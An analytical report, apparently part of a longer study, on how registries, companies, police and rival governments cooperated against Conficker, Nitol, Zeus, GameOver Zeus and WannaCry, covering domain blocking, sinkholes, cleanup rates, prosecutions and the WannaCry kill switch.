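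The group was also less independent of Washington than it may have looked. The US government funded SRI's research and had a contract with ICANN for managing the master list of domain endings. A Chinese official could easily have cited these ties as a reason to refuse. China's agreement suggests that it thought it had little to lose by helping.

### Why suspicion did not stop the blocking

People had many theories about who was behind the worm. Conficker A began by checking for a Ukrainian keyboard, so some analysts suspected its author was a Ukrainian trying to avoid breaking local law. It also looked up its targets' locations to skip computers in Ukraine. Version B dropped the keyboard check, but Bowden still described Ukraine as the suspected source when he discussed his book in PBS's *Book Chronicles Fight to Save Web From Sophisticated Computer Worm*.

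A Vietnamese security firm claimed that the worm came from China. Chinese hackers had reportedly been selling the exploit kit, which lent the claim some support, but anyone could have bought it. Others suspected a government because the author was so skilled and adapted so quickly. Conficker B used MD6, a cryptographic method that researchers had published only about ten weeks earlier, but a capable criminal could have read the same publication. The Rendon Group found little public evidence for a state author.

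Asking CNNIC to block the names would have made sense even if the Chinese government had written Conficker. The request would have revealed little, because the worm's author already knew which names it would use. A refusal would have looked suspicious. False cooperation would have been risky, since the group could check whether any .cn name was working. If a Chinese sinkhole had secretly sent the worm new instructions, the infected test machines that researchers were watching would have received them too.

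CNNIC didn't need to trust the Americans much either. SRI had published its analysis of the worm on 4 February, so Chinese engineers could generate the list of names themselves and compare it with the one they had received. CNNIC blocked the names on systems China controlled and could reverse this at any time. The blocking revealed nothing about Chinese networks. Sharing data on infected machines required more trust, because an enemy who received the data could use it, and it could not be taken back. This is probably why suspicion of China split the group over data but didn't stop the blocking.

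It also helped that the defenders accused no government. Microsoft offered its reward for information about an unknown criminal. If American officials had publicly blamed China in January, CNNIC might have hesitated to do anything that looked like an admission.

China also had its own machines to protect. Mueller and colleagues place most infections in Brazil, Russia, India and China, while the Rendon Group emphasises India and Brazil. This was probably partly because unlicensed copies of Windows were common in these countries, and their users were much less likely to install patches. The infections gave China a motive to help, but that may not be why it did. Millions of machines in such countries stayed infected, so protecting them was hardly an overriding priority. Neither of the two main accounts includes CNNIC's own explanation.

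Cleaning those machines from abroad would have been much more sensitive. Researchers knew of weaknesses that might have let them remove the worm remotely without asking the owners. Mueller and colleagues warn that some of the machines belonged to government bodies, and the governments concerned might have seen this as a political threat.

### Whether this was cooperation between states

Mueller and colleagues describe state authorities as "effectively absent" from the response. They treat it as a case of networked governance, in which independent organisations negotiate voluntarily and nobody above them can impose a decision. Van Roste's survey supports this from outside the United States. European registries heard about Conficker from ICANN, each other and the media, but not from national authorities.

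The registries were the only participants the group could not do without, yet they mostly did what ICANN and the core members asked. Almost all of those core members were based in the United States, and Mueller and colleagues compare the group to a "US-based club" that followed American security concerns. Schmidt compared it to an open-source software project, in which volunteers around the world produce something together. He found many similarities, but the security experts were much less open, because they shared information only with people they had vetted.

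Of the governments whose registries took part, China's is the most likely to have been involved. The Rendon Group writes that the "Chinese authorities" agreed to the request, and CNNIC's ties to the government make it unlikely that the registry acted without official approval. Even if the government was involved, it was dealing with foreign companies, volunteers and ICANN, so no American official had to make a promise to a Chinese one.

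It is also unclear how far CNNIC ever belonged to the group. Microsoft's announcement named it as a partner, but the Rendon Group's list of members includes Chile's registry and not CNNIC. The omission may mean little, since the list has 30 names and Microsoft counted more than 300 member organisations by November 2009. But it is consistent with the rest of this account, in which CNNIC blocked its names and collected its data at home while others argued about China on the mailing lists.

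Conficker is therefore good evidence that a government will let its registry help foreigners when the work takes little effort, is done within its own country and does not imply that it was at fault. It is much weaker evidence that rival governments can organise a joint defence. ICANN later proposed a permanent emergency centre for the domain name system to coordinate registries and security teams around the world, but the plan faltered. The procedure for waiving contract terms survived, but it applies only to general endings such as .com. For country registries, ICANN began collecting the name of a security contact at each one, so that it would know whom to ask next time.

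## Botnet takedowns across rival jurisdictions, 2010 to 2016

Registries could keep Conficker's author from reaching the infected machines but could not clean them. In the following years, defenders also targeted the servers and operators of other botnets. To do this, they needed foreign police to make arrests and internet providers to contact customers.

### Six years of cleaning up Conficker

Several wealthy countries set up national anti-botnet centres to help clean up infected computers. Germany's opened in 2010, and the internet industry association ran it with some government money. The centre identified infected customers, warned them through their internet providers, and offered free removal tools and a call centre. Australia, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands had similar schemes.

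*Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tested whether these centres made a difference. Conficker suited the test because its author had abandoned it, so the number of infected machines depended mostly on cleanup. The researchers used sinkhole logs from February 2009 to September 2014 to compare 62 countries, including Russia and China.

Sinkholes log IP addresses, which change more often in some countries than in others. A German customer typically got a new address every 24 hours, while a Dutch one could keep the same address for months. The researchers therefore counted addresses per hour and divided by each country's number of broadband subscribers. They left out India, where providers put many customers behind one address, and Malaysia, where the data had long gaps.

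In every country, infections grew to a peak, usually around the end of 2010, and then fell by a roughly constant percentage. The researchers described the decline as

bots(t) = H · e^(−γ(t − t_P))

where *H* is the height of the peak, *t_P* is the week it occurred and γ is the weekly rate of decline. The median γ was 0.009, so a typical country lost 1 − e^(−0.009 × 52), or 37 percent, of its infected machines each year. At that rate, half of them are still infected after 77 weeks. The slowest countries lost about 23 percent a year and the fastest more than 50 percent.

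Countries with anti-botnet centres did no better than the rest. A test comparing the two groups' rates of decline gave a p-value of 0.54, meaning a difference at least this large would appear about half the time even if the centres had no effect. With so few centres, the test could have missed a modest benefit, and staff in Germany said that much of their country's work on Conficker came before its centre opened. A large benefit would probably still have shown up.

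Participants in the German and Dutch schemes said they had passed the Conficker data to internet providers. The providers may have ignored it because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous. Asghari and colleagues consider ignoring it a mistake, because machines still infected with Conficker are vulnerable to other malware. In late 2014, 15 percent of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a botnet that robbed bank accounts, also appeared in Conficker's logs. Matching the addresses day by day lowered the overlap to 6 percent, which is still considerable.

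National differences were much larger at the peak, when between 0.01 percent and more than 1 percent of a country's broadband subscribers had Conficker. Even after the researchers allowed for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, software piracy and the country's general level of digital development explained 78 percent of the variation. Other things being equal, countries with high piracy had peaks 5.5 times as high as those with low piracy. Low digital development was associated with peaks 2.2 times as high. Users of unlicensed Windows often avoid updates for fear that one will disable their copy.

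These factors explain how widely Conficker spread in a country, but not how quickly infections declined. Belarus had a peak infection level well above the median but the fastest decline of all 62 countries. In many places the worm disappeared more slowly than the old versions of Windows it infected, so its victims probably replaced their computers less often than average.

Distrust between governments was therefore not the main obstacle to cleanup. Rich, friendly countries had sinkhole data and dedicated centres but still did not clean up measurably faster. Any refusal to help came from customers and perhaps their providers. Two North American providers told the researchers that some customers repeatedly ignored warnings, while others caught the worm again soon after removing it. Finland had consistently low infection rates, but it had been notifying the owners of infected machines since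 2005, years before Conficker appeared.

Nearly a million machines were still infected when the study ended. At the median rate of decline, about 110,000 would have remained infected by mid-2019, but *Report Details Why the Conficker Botnet Was Abandoned* (Bekker, 2019) gives an estimate of up to 500,000. The counting methods may differ, or the last machines may be the hardest to reach.

### Nitol and the Chinese sinkhole

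In 2012 Microsoft found that dishonest resellers were installing counterfeit copies of Windows that contained malware on new computers. Some of the malware belonged to a botnet called Nitol, whose machines received commands through 3322.org, a domain operated by Peng Yong in China. Customers could register subdomains such as example.3322.org, and about 70,000 of these subdomains served malware.

Microsoft sued and took control of the whole domain. This was possible because the registry for .org is American.

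For 16 days Microsoft blocked the malicious names and continued to answer requests for the others. It stopped more than 609 million connections from 7.65 million addresses, according to Microsoft's announcement of the settlement that followed. Under the terms:

- Peng got 3322.org back, and Microsoft dropped the lawsuit.
- Peng would redirect the malicious names to a sinkhole managed by CNCERT, China's national response team, and block further names as Microsoft and CNCERT found them.
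- He would help to identify the owners of infected computers in China and help them remove the malware.
- Microsoft would give its evidence to CNCERT, which would work with Peng to find the people behind the malicious names and deal with them under Chinese law.

In a set of slides by Zhao (2018), *Cyber Attacks and Countermeasures*, CNCERT credits itself with helping the two sides reach this agreement. Peng agreed only after losing control of his domain, so the case is poor evidence that a Chinese host would have helped if Microsoft had simply asked. CNCERT was in a more comfortable position than Peng, since it gained the sinkhole and the evidence, and Chinese authorities would decide whether to punish anyone.

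The arrangement also avoided the kind of dispute over infection data that had divided the Conficker Working Group. Microsoft had already sent the addresses it collected to Shadowserver and to more than 40 national response teams. After the settlement, CNCERT's sinkhole could log infected American machines too, which Microsoft had accepted in exchange for keeping the domain names blocked.

The two sides contained the botnet together and shared some of the cleanup, since Peng and CNCERT began coordinating warnings to victims on 26 September. Punishment was left to China, and Zhao's summary six years later mentions the settlement and the sinkhole but no arrests. Neither side publicly refused a request, perhaps because Microsoft did not ask China to hand anyone over.

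### Lists of infected machines in Asia

CNCERT also shared data on Nitol with its neighbours through an online platform belonging to APCERT, the association of Asia-Pacific response teams. The platform carried lists of machines infected with Conficker and Nitol, as well as malicious web addresses. Zhao lists 28 registered teams, 23 of which were using it. They came from places with serious disputes between them, including mainland China, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea, India and Vietnam.

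The number of items shared on the platform grew from 228 a month in late 2012 to 721 a month in the first nine months of 2016. In those nine months, sixteen teams received between 292 and 419 items each, or one or two a day. These add up to 6,104, close to the total of about 6,500 items shared. The platform therefore probably counted a list sent to sixteen teams as sixteen items, which would make the monthly figures overstate how much was shared.

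Japan's team received 419 items and Taiwan's 409, about as many as Australia's. CNCERT does not appear among the recipients, so these figures may mostly cover what China sent out. If so, the exchange is good evidence that China would warn its rivals about infections, but not that it would accept their warnings. Nor does it show that China would disclose its own infections, since telling Japan which Japanese machines have Nitol reveals little about China.

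The United States was outside the platform, but its national response team exchanged reports with the group through a mailing list, which carried a little over 100 emails. The figures do not include the number of machines cleaned as a result. The German and Dutch experience with Conficker suggests that delivering a list of infected machines was easier than getting them cleaned.

### The Zeus gang and the scareware ring

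Police were trying to catch a gang that had used the password-stealing program Zeus to take at least $79 million. MIT Technology Review's *Inside the FBI, Russia, and Ukraine’s failed cybercrime investigation* (2021) describes how the FBI asked for help from the Ukrainian security service, the SBU, and its Russian counterpart, the FSB. Four FSB agents came to a meeting in Kyiv and offered to exchange information about hackers. In June 2010, officers from several countries met outside Kyiv and planned simultaneous arrests for 29 September.

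The plan failed in both countries. Someone had already told Vyacheslav Penchukov, who led a crew in Donetsk, Ukraine, that the FBI was reading his messages. The SBU repeatedly postponed the Ukrainian raids and then lost track of him. It eventually detained five other people, none of whom stayed in custody for long. A former SBU officer blamed corruption, including a tip-off from the head of the unit that carried out the raids.

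The FSB stopped answering, for what the FBI's lead agent called "months of silence". Russian authorities later carried out a search warrant against a suspected money launderer in Moscow but gave the Americans only a fraction of what they had asked for. Earlier in the investigation, the Russians had steered the FBI away from the identity of Zeus's author. This account comes mostly from American investigators, and the FSB did not respond to the magazine's questions.

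In June 2011 the SBU announced that it had helped break up another gang, which had used Conficker to spread fake antivirus programs (scareware). WYSO (2011), an American public radio station, reported arrests in Ukraine, but the official statements describe only raids and interviews. According to IT World Canada, the SBU carried out 19 raids and interviewed 16 people, who indicated that they had used the worm.

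The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of the same operation, *Department of Justice Disrupts International Cybercrime Rings Distributing Scareware* (2011), thanks the SBU but never mentions Conficker. The only arrests it reports were in Latvia and involved a different gang. Asked about the worm, an FBI spokeswoman told the blog Krebs on Security only that there were "indications" that a variant had delivered some of the scareware. The blog also reported that the SBU's photograph of the seized computers was one the agency had already published after the Zeus raids the previous autumn.

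American courts did convict two members of the scareware ring. Danish police arrested Mikael Sallnert, a Swede, in January 2012, and Austrian police arrested Alexander Mihailovski, a Belarusian, in late 2015. Each country extradited the man it had arrested, and both men received four years in prison, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Belarus Native Involved in Credit Card Processing ‘Scareware’ Scheme Sentenced* (2017).

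Both processed the victims' card payments, and neither had written Conficker. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Payment Processor for Scareware Cybercrime Ring Sentenced to 48 Months in Prison*, Sallnert's service started around August 2008, three months before the worm appeared. The ring therefore did not depend on Conficker at first, and may just have paid the worm's author to deliver its product.

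Most experts now think Ukrainian criminals made the worm and then abandoned it because it had attracted too much attention, according to Mark Bowden's later reporting, which Bekker summarises. The Justice Department called Ukraine's help with the scareware investigation critical in both prosecutions. But Ukraine's constitution forbids extraditing its citizens, so even a friendly government could not have sent a Ukrainian author of the worm to an American court.

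### GameOver Zeus, 2014

Zeus's author remained active. A new version, GameOver Zeus, appeared around September 2011 and infected between 500,000 and a million computers. The FBI estimated that it caused more than $100 million in losses. GameOver Zeus also spread Cryptolocker, a program that locked people's files and demanded a ransom.

The takedown of GameOver Zeus in late May and June 2014 was much more elaborate than the defence against Conficker. The infected machines passed orders directly to one another, and if that network failed, they could look for a controller at 1,000 generated domain names a week. Defenders had to cut off both routes at once. Addis and Garrick (2014) describe in *Botnet Takedowns* how security companies attacked the direct connections while police seized servers in 11 countries. An American court authorised a substitute server to receive the machines' requests.

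The gang tried to regain control during the takedown. By the end of the first weekend, the operation had freed more than 300,000 computers from the gang, a U.S. Department of Justice official said.

The generated names fell under several countries' laws. Addis and Garrick list how each registry dealt with the names used by GameOver Zeus and Cryptolocker:

| Ending | Registry | How it dealt with the names |
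|---|---|---|
| .com, .net | VeriSign, United States | Obeyed an American court order |
| .org | Public Interest Registry, United States | Obeyed an American court order |
| .biz | Neustar, United States | Obeyed an American court order |
| .info | Afilias, United States | Obeyed an American court order |
| .co.uk (Cryptolocker only) | Nominet, United Kingdom | Marked the names for manual review |
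| .ru | ccTLD.ru, Russia | Blocked registration of the names |

The American court had no authority over the Russian registry, so it initially ordered American internet providers to block the .ru names for their customers. But only about a quarter of the machines infected with GameOver Zeus were in the United States, and the rest could still have reached the gang through a .ru name.

The American government asked ICANN to help get those names blocked in Russia. By November they were blocked there, and American providers no longer had to block them themselves, according to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania's *Second Amended Preliminary Injunction* (2014). A request through ICANN had also worked with China over Conficker. The request to Russia succeeded in a year when Russia and Ukraine were at war, even though Ukrainian police were taking part in the takedown.

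On 2 June the United States also announced charges against Evgeniy Bogachev, a Russian from the Black Sea town of Anapa, whom it described as an administrator of the botnet. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Leads Multi-National Action Against “Gameover Zeus” Botnet and “Cryptolocker” Ransomware* lists police forces from Europe, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and Canada as participants, but none from Russia or China. The charges did not stop the .ru block, perhaps because they named a private criminal and not the Russian state.

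The request for Bogachev himself failed. According to The Moscow Times (2014), an American official said the two governments were discussing how to get custody of him, though Russia does not extradite accused criminals. In February 2015 the FBI still believed he was in Russia. The FBI's head of cybercrime said the FSB had shown "tentative interest" in working together on such cases, but The Moscow Times (2015) noted that he did not connect this with Bogachev. The FBI offered $3 million for information leading to Bogachev's arrest, and he was still free in 2021.

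Russia may have had a particular reason to protect him. Researchers at the Dutch company Fox-IT found that his malware also searched infected computers for information about the military, police and intelligence services of countries such as Georgia and Ukraine. MIT Technology Review reports that experts suspect Russian intelligence used the botnet for spying, although the details of the relationship are unknown.

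Bogachev's freedom mattered because someone soon began rebuilding the botnet. By 10 July, researchers had found a new variant that no longer used direct connections between machines. It hid its servers behind a changing set of hacked computers and generated its own domain names, according to Krebs on Security (2014).

Cleanup went better than it had with Conficker. By July the number of infected machines had fallen by 31 percent, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Provides Update on Gameover Zeus and Cryptolocker Disruption*. A similar drop in Conficker infections had taken a typical country most of a year. In Britain, Addis and Garrick reported that the number of addresses contacting the sinkhole fell by two-thirds and the use of antivirus tools surged. People had a stronger reason to act because this malware could empty their bank accounts, and the police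 had used the news coverage to tell them how to remove it.

### How far the pattern goes

In the Nitol and GameOver Zeus cases, as with Conficker, organisations in China and Russia blocked malicious names on systems they controlled, and no suspect left either country for trial. But two cases are too few to establish a rule, particularly since companies and police tend to publicise operations that worked. If a registry quietly turned down a request in these years, there may be no public record of it.

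The Chinese and Russian parties also had little to gain by refusing. Microsoft already controlled 3322.org when it negotiated with Peng, and American providers were already blocking the .ru names. Neither case shows what would have happened if the defenders had depended entirely on a rival's goodwill, as they did with the .cn names in 2009.

Rivalry explains only part of why so few suspects were punished. Ukraine was working with the FBI in 2010, and the suspects there still escaped prison. American courts convicted two men over the scareware, a Swede and a Belarusian, but police had caught both outside their home countries, in Denmark and Austria. Suspects who stayed at home in Russia or Ukraine were fairly safe from punishment, whichever government sought them.

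## How WannaCry spread and was stopped, May 2017

The people who took down botnets from 2010 to 2016 had time for lawsuits, settlements and requests to foreign registries, but WannaCry did most of its damage in one weekend.

Like Conficker, WannaCry got into computers through a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files. The US National Security Agency had reportedly found the flaw and built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit it for spying. Microsoft published a patch for Windows Vista and later versions on 14 March 2017. On 14 April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue online, and on 12 May somebody released WannaCry, a worm that used it. Users of the versions covered by the March patch had 59 days to install it before the outbreak, twice as long as before Conficker. Windows XP users got a patch on the day of the outbreak, according to *WannaCry/WannaCrypt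 Ransomware Summary* (Ullrich, 2017).

### How the worm moved and locked files

Antiy's *In-Depth Analysis Report on WannaCry Ransomware* (2017), by a Chinese security company, and the analyses of other firms agree on the main steps. A computer that already has the worm attacks another one as follows:

1. It connects to port 445, the numbered channel that Windows uses for file sharing, and sends more data than Windows has reserved memory for. The excess overwrites neighbouring memory and lets the sender run instructions. This often fails, and the worm gives up on an address after five attempts.
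2. The worm uses a back door called DoublePulsar, another of the leaked tools, to deliver a copy of itself, which then starts.
3. The copy tries to reach a website at a long nonsense name under .com. If the site answers, the copy exits and does nothing else.
4. If nothing answers, the copy installs itself as a Windows service, attacks computers on the local network and then random addresses across the internet. It also unpacks a second program, which encrypts the user's files.

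The second program, the ransomware, encrypts each file with its own key. It encrypts that key with a public key made for the machine, and encrypts the machine's matching private key with a public key belonging to the worm's author. A public key can encrypt data but not decrypt it, so recovering the files requires a private key that only the author has. The program does all this without contacting anyone, so cutting off control servers, the main defence against Conficker, would not have saved any files from WannaCry.

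The ransom note demanded $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after three days. Victims who paid could not count on getting their files back, because most machines displayed the same few payment addresses and the worm's author could not easily tell who had paid. Some victims recovered files without paying. In Antiy's test, ordinary recovery software restored about 900 of 1,600 files, because the worm had only moved and deleted some of the originals.

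Windows XP probably contributed less to the spread than its age would suggest. *WannaCry*, an analysis by Kryptos Logic, the security company that ended up running the nonsense domain, describes tests on four unpatched systems. The worm infected Windows 7 after several attempts. None of the XP machines caught it over the network, though some crashed.

### Six hours on 12 May

Computers began looking up the nonsense name at about 8 a.m. UTC on Friday 12 May (4 p.m. in Beijing and 4 a.m. in Washington), according to MalwareTech's *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017). The worm infected 7,000 computers in the first hour, according to congressional testimony summarised by JD Supra.

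MalwareTech was the pseudonym of Marcus Hutchins, a 22-year-old British researcher at Kryptos Logic, who had taken the week off. He came home from lunch at about 2:30 p.m. and found reports of computers failing in hospitals across Britain. A fellow researcher helped him get a copy of the worm. When he ran it on a test system, it looked up an unregistered domain, so he registered it and pointed it at his company's sinkhole.

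This was routine for him, as he had registered several thousand unclaimed control-server names in the past year. *Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino, Chief Executive Officer, Kryptos Logic* (2017) puts the discovery of the name at about 10 a.m. in Washington (2 p.m. UTC). By then the worm had been spreading for six hours.

Hutchins did not yet know that he had stopped the worm. An analyst at another company asked him for his copy of the worm and could not get it to run. At 6:23 p.m. British time, Hutchins asked an employee to check whether the worm would switch to other names, as Conficker did. The employee reported the alarming news that registering the name had set off the encryption. Darien Huss, a researcher at the security company Proofpoint, had just tweeted the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm again and nothing happened. He then made the name unreachable from his test system and ran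 the worm once more. This time it locked his files, and he was delighted because this showed that registering the name had stopped the worm.

Hutchins thinks the check was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Some of the closed systems that researchers use to study malware answer every lookup, even for unregistered domain names. Malware can therefore detect such a system by looking up an unregistered name, and quit if it gets an answer. Another malicious program, Necurs, tests five random names for this purpose. WannaCry always tested the same name, so registering it caused every copy that could reach it to quit.

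Conficker's opponents had needed a fee waiver from ICANN, China's agreement and eventually the help of a hundred registries. WannaCry's kill switch was a single .com domain that anyone could buy cheaply. Buying it protected machines in Russia and China as soon as they could look up the domain, and no official in either country had to agree.

The defence was also easy to get around. The domain name was in the worm's code as plain text, and on 14 May altered copies appeared. Someone had changed two letters of the name in one version, and a researcher who blogs as msuiche (2017) registered the new name the same day and pointed it to the same sinkhole. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered another name on 15 May, when a copy of the worm was contacting that name about once a second.

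A third kind of copy had no working switch. Antiy's *关于“魔窟”（WannaCry）勒索蠕虫变种情况的进一步分析* (2017), a follow-up on the altered versions, found that it could spread but not encrypt files, because its maker had started from a copy with a broken ransomware file. Antiy could not tell whether this was deliberate. A competent criminal could have made a copy with working ransomware and no switch, so the defenders were lucky that nobody did so that weekend.

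### How many machines

People usually estimate that WannaCry hit 200,000 to 300,000 computers in 150 countries. Other counts range from tens of thousands to millions, partly because they measure different things.

| Figure | Source | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| About 35,000 | China's national response team, 14 May | Infected internet addresses, about 18,000 of them in China |
| 200,000 | Press reports | Probably an early summary of the sinkhole's data |
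| Over 300,000 | A US congressional statement, June | Infected computers |
| 416,989 | Hutchins, 19 May | Connections to the sinkhole, without web browsers |
| 727,000 | Kryptos Logic, late May | Addresses of likely victims over about two weeks |
| "A few hundred thousand" | Kryptos Logic, late May | Machines disrupted before the switch worked |
| 2 to 3 million | Kryptos Logic, late May | Further machines that the worm entered without locking files |
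| 1 to 2 million | Kryptos Logic, June | Machines affected before the switch worked |

The Chinese figures come from a report by the citizen-media site Global Voices, and the congressional one from the House Science Committee. Hutchins left browsers out because thousands of people were clicking on links to the domain that others had posted as the news spread, as MalwareTech (2017) explains in *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy*.

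Kryptos Logic estimated the number of infected machines behind each address from how often the worm contacts the domain. Each copy does so once when it starts, and a machine infected before the domain was registered does so again at every restart, which the company assumed happens one to three times a day. Some addresses made tens of thousands of contacts in a day, probably because they belonged to organisations with many computers behind a single address. One such organisation had no contacts in the first three days, one on 18 May and nearly 150,000 by 25 May. The company guessed that this meant at least 15,000 infected machines and possibly ten times as many. The range is wide because the worm can infect the same unpatched machine repeatedly.

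The count of 727,000 addresses is the most reliable of these numbers, but most of the addresses probably belonged to people who lost nothing. The sinkhole started working only when the kill switch did, so it could not record the worm locking files in the first six hours. Kryptos Logic had to estimate how many machines had their files locked in that period from how fast the worm spread afterwards. In under three weeks it raised the estimate from a few hundred thousand to between one and two million, and Neino's testimony does not explain the change. The company sold threat monitoring, so it had some reason to prefer the larger figure. The lower estimate is closer to the popular range, though that range seems to come largely from counting machines the kill switch had protected.

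### Damage in Britain, Russia and China

In Britain the worm hit one in five of 248 National Health Service groups. Hospitals cancelled or delayed thousands of treatments and turned patients away. The home secretary said that all but six of the groups were back to normal by Saturday (Associated Press, 2017, *An alert researcher, cooperation helped stem cyberattack*).

In Russia, WannaCry froze office computers at Megafon, a large mobile operator, and also hit the railways. The antivirus companies Kaspersky and Avast both said Russia had suffered most, but China's response team found half of the infected addresses in China. Antivirus companies mostly see infections among their own customers, and Kaspersky has many in Russia, so these rankings are weak evidence of which country was hit hardest.

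Chinese media reported infections at 29,372 institutions by the evening of 13 May, including 4,341 in education and research. Students lost theses, and the worm infected police networks, closing immigration offices in several cities. Many of PetroChina's fuel pumps stopped working from midnight on 13 May until noon the next day.

Most Chinese internet providers had blocked port 445, which should have kept the worm from crossing their networks. But Global Voices reports that universities, police and fuel stations had left the port open on their own networks. Antiy also found many victims on internal networks with no internet connection. Isolation offers little protection once an infected machine is inside, and computers on such networks cannot reach the kill-switch domain, so registering it would not stop the worm there. The fuel pumps failed after Hutchins had registered the domain, which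 would fit this explanation.

### What happened if someone blocked the name

Security staff normally block any domain name that malware contacts. Blocking WannaCry's domain was a mistake, because a copy that got no answer from it locked the machine. Ullrich and Antiy both told network managers to leave the domain reachable.

At least one internet provider seems to have made the mistake. A reader of Ullrich wrote that his Dutch provider had cut off his connection because his browser had looked up the name. An infected customer cut off the same way would have lost the protection. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped keep others from taking Hutchins's sinkhole for criminal equipment.

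Suppose two countries have the same number of unpatched computers. Country A orders its internet providers to block the worm's kill-switch domain, and country B leaves it reachable. A has 100 running copies of the worm, and each infects four more computers, three in A and one in B, because the worm searches local networks as well as random addresses.

| Round | New running copies in A | Copies that reach B and stop |
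|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 |
| 2 | 900 | 300 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 900 |

After three rounds, 4,000 machines in A have locked files, including the first hundred. The worm also got into 1,300 machines in B but locked no files there. These numbers are invented, and a real outbreak would slow down as it ran out of machines to infect, but A and B would still differ because copies that reach B don't spread any further. The outbreak in A keeps growing as long as each running copy infects more than one other machine in A.

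So a country that blocks the domain name mostly harms itself. A government could refuse to cooperate against WannaCry without putting a rival at much risk, as long as the rival's machines could reach the name, whereas one registry that refused to help against Conficker could expose infected machines everywhere. Country A could also unblock the name later without negotiating. New copies would stop as soon as its machines could reach the name, although copies already running could continue for up to a day and locked files would stay locked.

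When infected machines contacted the kill-switch domain, a foreign company received their addresses, which was a drawback for a suspicious government. The worm accepted an answer from any web server, so a government could avoid this by directing lookups of the domain to its own server and keeping the records in the country. Directing them to a machine without a web server would not stop the worm. Antiy recommended creating the domain inside closed networks, and Ullrich suggested the same for networks that could not reach the real one.

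No government is known to have blocked the kill-switch domain nationwide. Kryptos Logic suspected that some providers and firewall operators had blocked it, and its figures support this. A running copy of the worm stops searching for new victims after 24 hours and checks the domain again when the machine restarts. Yet the company thought most of the contacts it recorded in late May came from new break-ins. If both are right, the original worm was still running on machines that could not reach the domain, because someone had blocked it, the network was closed, or the connection was down when the machine started.

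The switch also made cleanup less likely, because people had less reason to rush to patch computers that seemed to work. On 8 and 9 June the sinkhole stopped about 275,000 infection attempts at one American hospital, which Neino thought was probably still unaware of them. In a later week, according to TechSpot's *WannaCry still lies dormant on thousands of computers*, 630,000 addresses in 194 countries were still contacting the domain. China, Indonesia and Vietnam accounted for nearly half the traffic.

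### Attacks on the sinkhole

All of these machines depended on one company's servers staying online. The servers nearly reached their limit within minutes of the registration, partly because Hutchins had sinkholed another very large botnet the week before. Attackers then tried to knock the servers offline with many floods of traffic, the first from Mirai, a botnet of hijacked devices.

If the servers had gone down for long that weekend, copies of the worm would have started locking files again. The servers stayed up with help from the hosting company OVH. Amazon and Cloudflare later offered free support, and Kryptos Logic eventually moved the domain's hosting to Cloudflare. Neino told Congress that Kryptos Logic had not identified who attacked the servers. The attackers may have wanted to revive the worm, or may just have enjoyed attacking a famous target.

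On 14 May Hutchins tweeted that it "looks like someone in China attempted to steal the domain". He based this on an email he had received the night before, and posted the link from it because the link had expired. IBTimes UK reported the claim in *Chinese hackers try to take control of WannaCry ransomware kill switch*, citing only the tweet as evidence. Anyone who stole the domain could have switched the worm back on or, as a Kaspersky researcher told the press, just counted the victims.

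This is weak evidence. Hutchins probably did receive a suspicious message, but the tweet does not show who sent it, and a sender can easily appear to be in another country. Nothing links the attempt to the Chinese government or the worm's author, and Kryptos Logic's account two weeks later of the attacks on its sinkhole does not mention it. A Chinese official would also have had little reason to switch the worm back on, because the kill switch was protecting so many Chinese machines.

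### National responses side by side

The governments' own accounts describe separate efforts that overlapped in time. The Chinese times below are converted from what is assumed to be Beijing time.

| Time (UTC) | Where | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May, 08:00 | Worldwide | Lookups of the kill-switch domain begin |
| 12 May, 12:20 | China | The national response team, CNCERT, declares its highest level of emergency |
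| 12 May, about 14:00 | Britain | Hutchins finds and registers the domain |
| 12 May, about 19:00 | United States | The Department of Homeland Security has all the major internet providers on the phone or in its operations room |
| 12 May, 21:38 | China | Antiy publishes its first analysis |
| 13 May, 01:00 | United States | More than 30 companies have joined the department's calls |
| 14 May, 07:00 | China | CNCERT issues response manuals and considers the spread under control |

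According to Zhao's slides, CNCERT had Antiy and another Chinese security company, Qihoo 360, analyse the worm and build defensive tools on 13 May. The next day, CNCERT and the Ministry of Public Security's information-sharing platform recommended Antiy's tools. That evening, Antiy published a guide to switching on computers safely, in time for Monday morning.

Washington got its first warning from "our partners in the Asia-Pacific region" and then more information from Europe, the official Jeanette Manfra said at a White House briefing that December. Her department contacted hospitals, checked federal systems and published a technical alert with the FBI on the night of the attack.

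Britain's NCSC ran the information-sharing platform where Hutchins had seen the hospital reports, and it used his data to warn British victims. Europol, the European Union's police agency, called for a complex international investigation.

The domain was already active before most of the Chinese and American work began, though both countries judged their responses favourably. American providers joined the calls about five hours after the registration. Manfra credited investment and preparation for the light damage in the United States, while her colleague Tom Bossert admitted at the same briefing that "to some degree, we got lucky". The sinkhole blocked about seven million attempts in the United States within a month, so many American machines could still have been infected. CNCERT's claim of control has a similar weakness, since Kryptos Logic recorded a sharp jump in contacts from China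 some days into the outbreak. The Chinese tools may well have helped, particularly on closed networks, but their effect is hard to separate from that of the kill switch.

Much information did cross between rival countries, mostly in public. Antiy's engineers used the British discovery of the kill switch. They also built a decryption tool after a researcher, Adrien Guinet, found that some infected machines still held a usable key in memory. Mistakes spread publicly too. On 13 May a Kaspersky researcher tweeted that copies without a kill switch existed. The company retracted this the next day, but Chinese media had already spread the story, according to Antiy. The Beijinger's *Here's What We Know About How WannaCry Ransomware Has Affected China* describes a warning by three Beijing agencies on 14 May about a "WannaCry 2.0" without the switch. By the time Antiy published its correction, it had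 found a real copy without the switch.

Kryptos Logic, a private company, also prepared regular lists of infected addresses for response teams worldwide, and the FBI and the Shadowserver Foundation helped to warn victims outside Britain. CNCERT may have received lists this way, but none of these accounts names it as a recipient.

There is even less sign of direct exchange between the American and Chinese governments. Their response teams could already reach each other through the Asia-Pacific teams' mailing list, but Zhao records no message about WannaCry on it. Manfra did not name the partners who first warned the United States. They could in principle have included China, though American officials would more naturally call Japan or Australia a partner.

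## Who was blamed for WannaCry, 2017 to 2020

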